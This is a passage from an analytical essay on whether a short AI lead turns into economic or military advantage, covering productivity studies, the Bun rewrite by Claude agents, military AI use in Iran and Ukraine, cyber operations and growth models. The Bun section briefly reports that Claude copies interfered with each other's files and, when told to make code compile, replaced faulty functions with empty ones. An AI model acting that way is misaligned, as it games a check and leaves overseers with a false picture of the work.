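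Eighty percent of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, but people are poor judges of this. In a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

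McKinsey classes 6 percent of respondents as high performers, meaning they attribute at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of other respondents. On these figures, only about one in six of the organizations that had redesigned their work was a high performer, compared with about one in 40 of those that had not. The survey is often cited as evidence that redesign pays, and redesign may well help, but most of the organizations that tried it had not yet seen a large profit from AI.

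### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives a reason to expect such a delay. To benefit from a new general-purpose technology, a firm has to train staff, clean up its records and reorganize jobs. Like building a factory, this work creates value that lasts for years. National statisticians count the factory as investment but mostly treat reorganization as an ordinary running cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are reorganizing and grows too fast once they benefit. On a graph, it dips and then climbs, like a J.

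A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them work on reorganization instead. Then all 100 make goods again and produce 15 percent more than before.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganizing | Goods produced | Goods plus value of reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
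| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $11.5 million | $11.5 million |

Counting only goods, measured productivity would fall by 10 percent in year 1 and rise by 28 percent in year 3. Actual productivity was flat in year 1 and rose by 15 percent in year 3. The last column values reorganization at its cost, which overstates the output of a firm whose reorganization fails.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed, once they included the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. They inferred the size of that investment from companies' stock-market values, so the estimate would be too high if investors had overvalued those companies.

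*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 to measure the effects of AI directly. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, especially at older businesses, but early adopters that survived later grew faster than others. The AI was mostly machine vision and prediction rather than language models, but it was used in factories, where a lead in AI would matter most for making weapons.

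The J-curve is easy to misuse, because a firm in the dip looks just like one that has wasted its money. Anyone who cites it to explain disappointing results should be able to identify the reorganization and say when it should raise productivity. The J-curve also makes countries harder to compare. If American firms were reorganizing around AI faster than Chinese ones, American productivity might look worse for several years even as the United States gained an advantage.

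### Normal technology and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the fullest argument that these delays will last. They separate four processes that people often treat as one when discussing AI progress. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organizations and laws change to make good use of them. These processes move at different speeds. A laboratory can release a much better model every few months, but a company can't retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures that often. According to a survey they cite, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

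Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes software for American hospitals, sold a tool that predicted which patients would develop sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor think that regulators and customers will keep demanding evidence from real use before they trust AI with such decisions. A better model might pass trials more easily, but researchers would still have to wait just as long to see whether patients got ill or recovered.

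Aschenbrenner had already given the best reply in *Situational Awareness*. He agreed that firms have to do a lot of tedious work to benefit from current models, but he expected AI that could join a company as a remote employee does, by reading its documents, using its software and asking colleagues questions. Firms already know how to absorb new employees, so they would have much less to reorganize. He also thought such AI could arrive before firms had finished adapting to weaker models, in which case the economic gains would come suddenly. It could also do some of the reorganizing, for instance by cleaning up records or replacing old software.

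In July 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecasting group AI Futures Project published a response, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that AI was already spreading quickly in serious work, because doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. This is a good objection to the idea that institutions control adoption, but a weaker one to the claim that organizations change slowly, since a doctor who consults a chatbot still works in the same hospital with the same procedures.

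That September, in *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to some of their critics that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they wrote a joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project for the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI at least as capable as people across the board. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the near future. The two camps still disagree about how soon such systems will come, but much less about what they would do. For a country hoping to profit from a lead, the delays in today's firms are therefore a poor guide to what would happen after strong AGI.

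### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

A software project in May 2026 offers a partial test of whether capable agents can avoid the delays. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, gets about 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written most of it in Zig, a programming language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. He wanted to move it to Rust, which catches many such mistakes before the program runs. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), three engineers would have needed about a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. With an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, he did it in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices.

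At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two others looked for faults and another made the corrections. Sumner gave the copies a guide to translating Zig into Rust, watched their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, some copies interfered with others' files. Later, when told to make the code compile, Claude replaced faulty functions with empty ones.

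The rewrite supports the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in two ways. First, AI did nearly all the checking as well as the writing, so the code didn't queue for human review as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Second, the rewrite replaced working software that the owner would otherwise have kept. Mill owners waited for their steam engines to wear out, but firms won't have to wait for old software to do so if they can replace it this cheaply.

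But Bun was unusually easy to check. Its tests made more than a million checks of whether the program did what it should, and they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz says anyone repeating the project would need equally strong tests, a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing if it would work. Most of a company's work has no such tests. The rewrite also required hardly anyone to work differently, because the new Bun was meant to behave like the old one.

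Getting the new version to users took much longer than writing it. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, and says that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, began using it on 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) supports this, having found the unreleased version number in his own copy of Claude Code. The general release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), followed on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. AI made the writing about 33 times faster, but if a rewrite by hand would also have needed 14 weeks between merging and release, the whole project was only about four times faster. Four is a cautious figure, because some of those weeks went on new features rather than on checking the rewrite. Both figures depend on Sumner's own guess that three engineers would have needed a year, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude.

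### From firms to whole economies

Adding up results from individual firms can overstate the gain to a country. A company that uses AI to release a better app may simply take customers from another company. Software is also a small part of the economy, and developers are about 1 percent of American workers. If they all released 30 percent more software that was equally valuable, the direct gain would probably be less than 1 percent of national output. The indirect gain could be much larger, because nearly every industry uses software, but none of these studies measures it.

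Studies of existing firms can also miss gains. A new company can build its operations around AI from the start and take business from competitors that are still reorganizing. Surveys of established firms would show little improvement until late in that process, when some of the firms had closed. A country where new companies can easily replace old ones might therefore turn AI into output faster than studies of its existing firms would predict.

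None of this research shows whether American or Chinese firms turn AI into output faster. Daniotti and colleagues come closest. They found that the United States has a modest and shrinking lead over other countries in the share of code that AI writes, which measures use rather than output.

The results are hardest to apply to AI that is much more capable than the systems studied. Demirer's elasticity of 0.25 describes a process in which people still review and release the software, so it would not apply if AI took over that work. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30 percent, so better tools have produced more finished software. But commits grew even faster, so the gain in releases shrank as a fraction of the gain in commits.

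Better AI may also have less of an advantage outside software. Sumner could let Claude break a copy of Bun thousands of times with few consequences. An AI that reorganized a hospital or a steelworks could practise on a simulation, but it would have to work with real patients or steel to find out what the simulation had left out.

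## Evidence from armed forces now using AI

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is probably the best-documented case of a military using a frontier language model in a large campaign. The American military used Anthropic's Claude to help choose targets, and struck more than 13,000 in 38 days. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) accepts that AI made the bombing much faster and larger, but finds that this did not bring strategic success. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

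### Choosing targets in Iran

American forces picked targets with the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir built for the Pentagon. It puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. Computer vision, a kind of AI that recognizes objects in images, marks possible targets. An officer checks the marks, compares the aircraft and missiles within reach, and orders a strike from the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. With Claude, they can also ask questions about the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

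Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. The official said American forces could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Claude was added. CSIS traces the claim of a fivefold gain from language models to an anonymous official in *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. So the figures probably come from one unnamed person at an agency that helped build the system, and nobody has published the measurements behind them.

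Even if the figures are accurate, they measure planning rather than bombing. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, but after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A capacity of 1,000 targets a day was therefore enough for almost the whole campaign, and raising it to 5,000 can't have added many strikes. Aircraft, bombs and the supply of worthwhile targets presumably limited the number of strikes.

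The earlier increase, from under 100 to 1,000, could have mattered more. But in 1991 coalition aircraft made roughly 40,000 strikes on Iraqi forces in 43 days, more than 900 a day, without any such software. The comparison is inexact because several strikes often hit the same target, but a large enough staff could evidently plan a very large air campaign by hand.

The clearest gain from AI is that it saves labour. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting unit that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than wars, but even a tenth of that saving would be valuable.

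None of this established that the United States was winning. Steckler compares the campaign to Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of success. He was writing less than six months after the war began and gives no formal test of strategic success. But his basic point is sound, because commanders can find radar stations faster without knowing which losses would make Iran's government give in. Outsiders can't tell how the campaign would have gone without Maven, and according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the system had achieved in Iran. Iran is also much weaker than China, so even a clear victory would have been weak evidence about a war between near-equals.

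Speed can also spread mistakes, because software that works from an old map will produce wrong targets as quickly as right ones. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a preliminary military assessment that American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was more likely to be the cause than new technology, and AI's part in the strike remains unclear.

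### Eight barriers to wider use

Steckler chose autonomous drones as his main case because they are among the hardest military uses of AI. He builds on Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory but adds obstacles outside the armed forces, such as Congress and the shortage of factories. The table's right-hand column summarizes what he expects in a total war against a country such as China.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
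|---|---|---|
| Technical | The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Eases partly, since money can't solve every problem quickly |
| Cultural | The Army spent a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones that couldn't keep up with them | Eases after early setbacks |
| Bureaucratic | The Replicator program promised thousands of drones within two years and delivered hundreds | Eases quickly |
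| Political | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone, the Global Hawk | Eases first |
| Industrial | A builder of unmanned ships has to compete with data centres for the same engines | Eases partly, but missing components stay missing |
| Testing | The Fire Scout unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013, and the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019 | Eases a lot for cheap systems |
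| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI software update during fighting in 2024, unsure about using it in combat | Remains difficult |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Eases partly, but commanders keep the final say |

The Army's experience with Shadow drones shows that adoption figures can be misleading. Steckler's squadron was named the top aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. A survey would have counted it as a user, along with some units that had started leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war.

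Replicator failed for more ordinary reasons. It had no budget line of its own, so the services that paid for it insisted on their usual contracts. Most of the drones it delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, whereas most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

A total war would mainly remove the barriers that depend on priorities, because Congress would pass budgets and officials would waive rules. It would do less to remove barriers that depend on physical production or on training large numbers of people. Ukraine, for example, was already fighting for survival when the United States agreed in May 2023 to let it have F-16 fighters, a proven design from the 1970s. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months before they could fly them consistently. Steckler fears that a war with China could be lost before such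 changes were complete.

American forces have moved faster at least once. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. That interval is not much longer than the present gap between American and Chinese AI. But the company copied the design from Iran's Shahed drone, and it is unclear whether it could build LUCAS in very large numbers.

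A country that leads in AI can't count on war to speed up its military use of AI more than its rival's. War would give China the same reasons to cut procedures, and China would start with most of the world's drone industry.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has had as strong a reason as any country to adopt AI quickly. It makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses roughly 9,000 a day. Most are small quadcopters that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact, so Ukrainian companies have added AI that keeps the drone flying towards the target the pilot chose. One company, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for $300 per drone.

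According to a March 2025 CSIS report that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If a basic drone costs $500 and 15 percent arrive, each arrival costs about $3,300. Adding a $300 AI module and raising the success rate to 75 percent would cut that by two-thirds, to about $1,070, even though each drone would cost 60 percent more. But drones that reach a target don't always destroy it, and Steckler notes that the strikes remain imprecise.

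Drone pilots are still essential. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 in 2025, and soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Several drones can now share information as a swarm, but at least one person still controls them. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called claims about swarming "overstated". Fully autonomous systems are rare because people still outperform them.

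The Ukrainian and Russian armies both adapt within weeks. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and now it can take as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a new drone fails, his unit stops using it. Engineers who make Russia's Lancet, a $30,000–35,000 attack drone, respond to operators' complaints within weeks, according to Ruzic's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026). Russia claimed in 2024 that 77.7 percent of Lancets hit their targets, but Ruzic acknowledges that outsiders can't verify how often they fail.

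Armies can counter a new technology with a simpler one. Both armies also fly drones controlled through long fibre-optic cables, which defeat jamming without AI. Ukraine's leaders at first resisted these drones because they seemed primitive, and Russia gained an early advantage. Adopting new technology quickly has helped Ukraine hold off a larger army, but when both sides can respond in weeks, neither keeps an improvement to itself for long.

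Ruzic argues that shortages made Russian weapons more effective by forcing engineers to favor low cost and speed. That may explain the Lancet, but Ukraine's record fits Steckler's account better. Ukrainian officials kept their slow tests until the invasion made delay more dangerous than failure. Ruzic himself doubts that countries at peace could copy the whole system.

### American orders and Chinese purchases

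The Pentagon is trying to get some of this speed without a major war. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as it now calls itself, ordered officials to make the latest AI models available to its forces within 30 days of public release. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. Seven projects, including drone swarms and AI agents for managing battles, had six months to produce a first demonstration. In its strategy, the department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

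This is one of many orders the Pentagon has issued to buy things faster. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* identifies three ways it could fail. Wider data sharing gives spies more to steal, the 30-day rule may tie the armed forces to a few suppliers, and officials may not comply.

A dispute with Anthropic soon showed the danger of relying on few suppliers. The company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the model within six months. CSIS quotes the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, as saying he couldn't easily turn on other models because classified systems take a lot of work to connect. Six months is much longer than the 30 days in which the department wants to adopt each new model.

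Evidence about China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is much more limited. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted AI to track American ships and submarines, recommend targets and predict political unrest. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system. Because armed forces request what they lack, these documents are evidence of China's intentions and perhaps of its weaknesses. They also exclude classified projects.

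| Kind of evidence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and orders | The January 2026 strategy | Writings on "intelligentized" warfare |
| Purchasing | A request for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related system | More than 9,000 requests to suppliers and 2,857 contract awards in 2023–24 |
| Exercises and displays | A team of 20 matching a unit of more than 2,000 | Drills with AI target recognition, and drone swarms on display |
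| Use in war | More than 13,000 targets in Iran | None known |

Many analysts believe that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which directs civilian technology into the armed forces, lets it adopt AI faster than the United States. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* offers some support, since it found that PLA contracts went to 1,560 organizations. But it also found that state-owned firms and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA still win the most work. Ruzic, who thinks China combines Western technology with Russian speed, says he had to infer this from outside because the PLA's internal processes are opaque.

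The best evidence beyond paperwork comes from military exercises. *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, an article by Syria's state news agency, SANA, summarizes a US congressional commission's November 2026 report. According to the commission, PLA exercises in 2026 used AI to recognize targets, assign weapons to them and advise commanders. But Chinese researchers complain that they lack varied, real-world data for training unmanned systems. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, while the United States has two decades of recent combat data.

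China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and hope that AI advice will make up for PLA officers' lack of combat experience, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. China could therefore gain more than the United States from good decision software, but it also has fewer experienced officers to notice when the software is wrong.

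Political agreements may slow the United States and China a little. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports the US treasury secretary's account of a deal in November. Such a general promise leaves each country to decide how much human involvement is enough. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons already require "appropriate levels of human judgment" without saying what is appropriate.

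### A lead of months and years of adoption

The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, calls a lead of three to six months in AI models "effectively meaningless" militarily, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. The evidence on drones and fighter aircraft supports the claim that this takes years. Slow adoption alone doesn't make the lead meaningless, because if both sides are equally slow, the leader's advantage arrives later but lasts just as long. Still, an advantage of a few months is worth little between two armies that change slowly.

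An army also adopts AI more than once, contrary to what the claim implies. Project Maven began in 2017, so the whole system took about nine years to reach a major war. In November 2024, less than 16 months before the war with Iran, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks. The first language model therefore reached the war in at most a fifth of the time the whole system took. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target, later models will take even less time.

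But some of those models will be hard to run where troops need them, so a new model could reach headquarters in a month and still take years to reach the front. Daily use of Maven during the Iran campaign peaked at about 20 billion tokens, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that his biggest fear was failing to keep up with demand for computing power. Dotterrer writes in an article for the Modern War Institute that a model in a Virginia data centre is no use to a ship or forward base that has lost its connection.

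In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) worries that China can copy a public model before American forces finish integrating it, and proposes paying AI companies to give the Pentagon exclusive access before release. If China matches a model seven months after release and the Pentagon needs nine months to integrate it, the Pentagon finishes two months after China catches up and fails the strict test. With three months of early access, it finishes one month before China has an equivalent. The scheme would be much less useful for weapons that take five years to build.

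China can also benefit from American models without building equally capable ones. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. China's lag in such uses may therefore be shorter than the gap between the two countries' own models.

### Cyber operations as a faster route

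Cyber operations may avoid many of these delays, because a cyber unit can test a new model on a copy of a network instead of waiting for a factory. If the leader was seven months ahead of a rival, and its cyber unit received a new model after one month and needed two more to use it well, the unit would be ready four months before the rival had an equivalent model. The two months are a guess, since no armed force publishes how long its cyber units take to learn to use a new model.

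Hackers can turn a ready-made capability into an attack within weeks. In April 2017 an unidentified group published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within a month North Korean hackers had used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. In June Russia's military intelligence service used the same tool in NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine but did billions of dollars of damage around the world, including to Russian companies. Both attacks caused indiscriminate disruption rather than a planned military effect.

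Attacks on chosen targets have taken longer. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a study of Russian operations against Ukraine, argues that hackers must trade off speed, the intensity of the damage and control over it. Russian hackers spent about 19 months preparing the December 2015 attack that cut power to some 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored power within hours. AI could shorten much of this preparation, because it is skilled work on computers. But an attacker still needs troops or missiles ready to exploit a brief disruption. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems as it invaded in February 2022, but Ukraine kept fighting.

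The UK AISI and CAISI test of Kimi K3 suggests that the American lead in AI is unusually large in cyberattacks. Such a lead could matter more than an equal one in mathematics, because an attack that stops halfway may achieve nothing. But the test used a simulated network, without the people who would try to detect and remove an intruder from a real one.

China's military is preparing to use the AI models it has. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and other models in cyber training exercises, according to a report by two US House committees summarized in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The report also cites procurement records in which the PLA sought servers to run such models for a command system. This evidence comes from a rival government and covers training and purchasing, not attacks. If Chinese units can put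 new models to use as quickly as American ones, the American advantage in cyber operations would begin almost as soon as the US has better models and last about as long as its lead in models.

The leader could also use that time to find and repair faults in its own software before its rival can use AI to find them. Repairs spread more slowly than attacks, because thousands of hospitals, power companies and military bases have to install them. A country that led in cyber capability might therefore be able to do great damage and still be vulnerable to attack.

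A cyber lead would bring military dominance over a nuclear power only if it could stop that power from retaliating. The public tests of AI models use company networks and browser flaws, so they provide no evidence that any model could disable missile submarines at sea or the isolated systems that command them.

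## Growth models of a country that pulls ahead

A six-month lead in AI could affect the size of a country's economy more than the equipment of its army, because an economy can reinvest its gains. How much more depends on the type of growth. If two identical economies grow at the same constant rate, the one that starts earlier stays ahead by the same percentage. If growth keeps accelerating, its percentage lead grows, without limit in the simplest models.

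### What six months are worth

Under exponential growth, output doubles every D years. A country with a head start of L years has completed L/D more doublings than an otherwise identical rival, so the ratio of their outputs is

2^(L/D).

L is the window of advantage, which equals the lag in AI models only if both countries put AI to use equally fast. The table uses a six-month head start.

| Output doubles every | Growth per year | Leader's output divided by follower's |
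|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | 1.01 |
| 2.6 years | 30% | 1.14 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1.41 |
| 3 months | 1,500% | 4 |
| 27.5 days | About 980,000% | 99 |

People who write about AI and growth often call growth "explosive" only when it exceeds 30 percent a year, about ten times the world's recent average. Growth at 30 percent would make an economy almost 14 times larger in a decade, but it would leave the leader only 14 percent larger than its rival.

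Superexponential growth can do more with the same head start. The usual simple version makes the growth rate proportional to output:

dY/dt = aY²,

where Y is output and a is a constant. An economy that has doubled grows twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 2.5 years, the next takes 1.25, and the whole endless series adds up to only five years. Output in the equation therefore becomes infinite on a definite date. When the leader has x years left before its date, the follower has x + L, and the ratio of their outputs is

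(x + L)/x.

In the next table, the leader starts five years before its date and is again half a year ahead.

| Time left, x | Leader's output compared with its start | Leader's next doubling takes | Leader's output divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 2.5 years | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 10 times | 3 months | 2 |
| 18 days (0.05 years) | 100 times | 9 days | 11 |
| About 2 days | 980 times | 22 hours | 99 |

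After four and a half years of extraordinary growth, the leader is only twice the follower's size. Nearly all the divergence comes in the last few weeks, when the leader would have to double its output in days. A real economy would hit some limit before then, and the value of the head start depends on when it hits that limit.

The leader can become dominant at less extreme growth rates if growth stays fast after it stops accelerating. Suppose both countries follow this curve until output doubles every 27.5 days and then hold that pace. The leader reaches that pace first, when its output is 5.6 times the follower's. When the follower reaches it six months later, the leader's output is 99 times the follower's. But by then the leader's output would be about 4,500 times its starting level, so this route to dominance also requires an enormous amount of production.

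### How AI could make growth accelerate

Growth in rich countries has been fairly steady partly because firms can buy more machines but not more people to operate them, and extra machines add little without operators. If AI and robots could do all human work, firms could buy labor too. Suppose a machine that does one person's job costs $100,000 and produces $60,000 of output a year. If its owners spent half of that output on more such machines, the number of machines would grow by 30 percent a year, ignoring wear, even without new inventions.

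That growth is still exponential. It accelerates if the extra workers also do research, because the machines then improve as they multiply. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, discuss both effects and weigh nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want. They think most are unlikely to be decisive and conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, though they caution against high confidence.

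How broadly AI can automate jobs is crucial, because a few jobs it can't do may hold back all the others. Regulation also matters, since a rule that slows only the leading country might erase its advantage while barely affecting world growth.

### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think AI will speed up growth much more slowly than this. An economy needs many kinds of work that can't easily replace one another, and free software doesn't rewire a building or look after a confused patient at night. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that stay slow "weak links". If AI did a share s of the economy's work infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

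(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between kinds of work, which they set at 0.3.

They apply the formula to all work people could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.3, infinitely good AI raises output by 19 percent (the paper prints 18). With σ = 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and with σ = 0.75 output more than triples. Most of the gain arrives long before AI is infinitely good. At σ = 0.5, making the same work ten times as productive raises output by 43 percent.

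These gains are too low in one respect. The formula leaves everything else unchanged, so the people who used to do the automated work, about half the workforce, contribute nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the model would give a gain of 48 percent at σ = 0.3 and 100 percent at σ = 0.5. Even these would be one-time increases in output, far short of explosive growth.

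Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which AI gradually takes over more tasks, including research. Their results, from a preliminary version of the paper dated March 2026, depend on how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving as they have across American private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is about 6 percent in 2030 and almost 10 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060.

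The difference comes from a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines raise output. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this loop with one number. Each round adds more than the one before if the number is above 1, and less if it is below 1, in which case growth eventually settles at a steady rate. In the version where the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero, the number is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. Even 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, but the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly.

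If people always have to do a few percent of tasks, there is no explosion at either speed. Growth accelerates for decades and then falls to the rate at which people get better at those last tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. A head start would then matter less, because two economies half a year apart are almost the same size when both grow that slowly, even if the leader was once far ahead. A leader would have to use its advantage while growth was fast.

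The paper's historical estimates are less reliable than their precision makes them look. No record exists of which tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate this, a step they call "heroic". Their central estimate is that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

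Other writers have disputed the pace of automation rather than the logic of weak links. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), quotes 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fastest case, apparently from a later version of the paper, but forecasts at least 30 percent, expecting automation to come sooner. Conversable Economist, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), sides with Jones and expects the effect on total growth to look modest for years. For a country half a year ahead, 13 percent growth would mean an economy 6 percent larger than its rival's in 2040, and 30 percent growth would mean one 14 percent larger.

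Weak links may make AI more useful for attacking a rival than for speeding up growth. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they slow the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, since breaking one link can damage the whole chain. A country has to automate nearly every task to grow much faster, but it could hurt a rival badly by using AI to disable the rival's payment system.

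### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents a model of the world economy in which investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. In the model, growth during automation is between two and 20 times the usual 3 percent a year.

In GATE, growth becomes explosive well before AI can do every task. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent once it can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent. Weak links also limit growth in GATE, but less strongly, because its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61. Using that elasticity in Jones and Tonetti's formula would raise the gain from automating all computer work from 19 percent to about 87 percent.

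The elasticity can't be the whole explanation, because Potlogea and Ho say that much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent the acceleration. The speed of automation probably matters more. Jones and Tonetti infer that speed from 70 years of American history, whereas in GATE it depends on how much computing power the world buys. The model's best plan for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about a quarter of world output. A year later, the four biggest American investors planned to spend a combined $650 billion.

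Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain this discrepancy, and they consider the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They tried to lower the forecast growth by assuming that investors in research capture only part of its benefits and don't know how much work AI will be able to do, and that displaced workers never find other jobs. With all three assumptions, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around when AI can do them all.

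GATE's results depend most on the assumption that AI can replace labour in any task without extra equipment. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive work, so a digital plumber needs computing power but no robot. The model also leaves out most of what slows the conversion of AI capability into economic output, such as the time firms take to reorganize. But it also omits technological progress outside AI, which would make growth even faster.

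GATE can't show one country overtaking another, because its single planner invests on behalf of the whole world. But applying the head-start formula to its growth rates, or to those of Jones and Tonetti, gives an estimate of how far ahead a six-month lead would put one of two otherwise identical countries.

| Model and setting | Growth per year | Leader's extra output | Assumption that matters most |
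|---|---|---|---|
| Weak links, private business | 2.5% in 2075 | 1% | Machines keep improving at their past rate |
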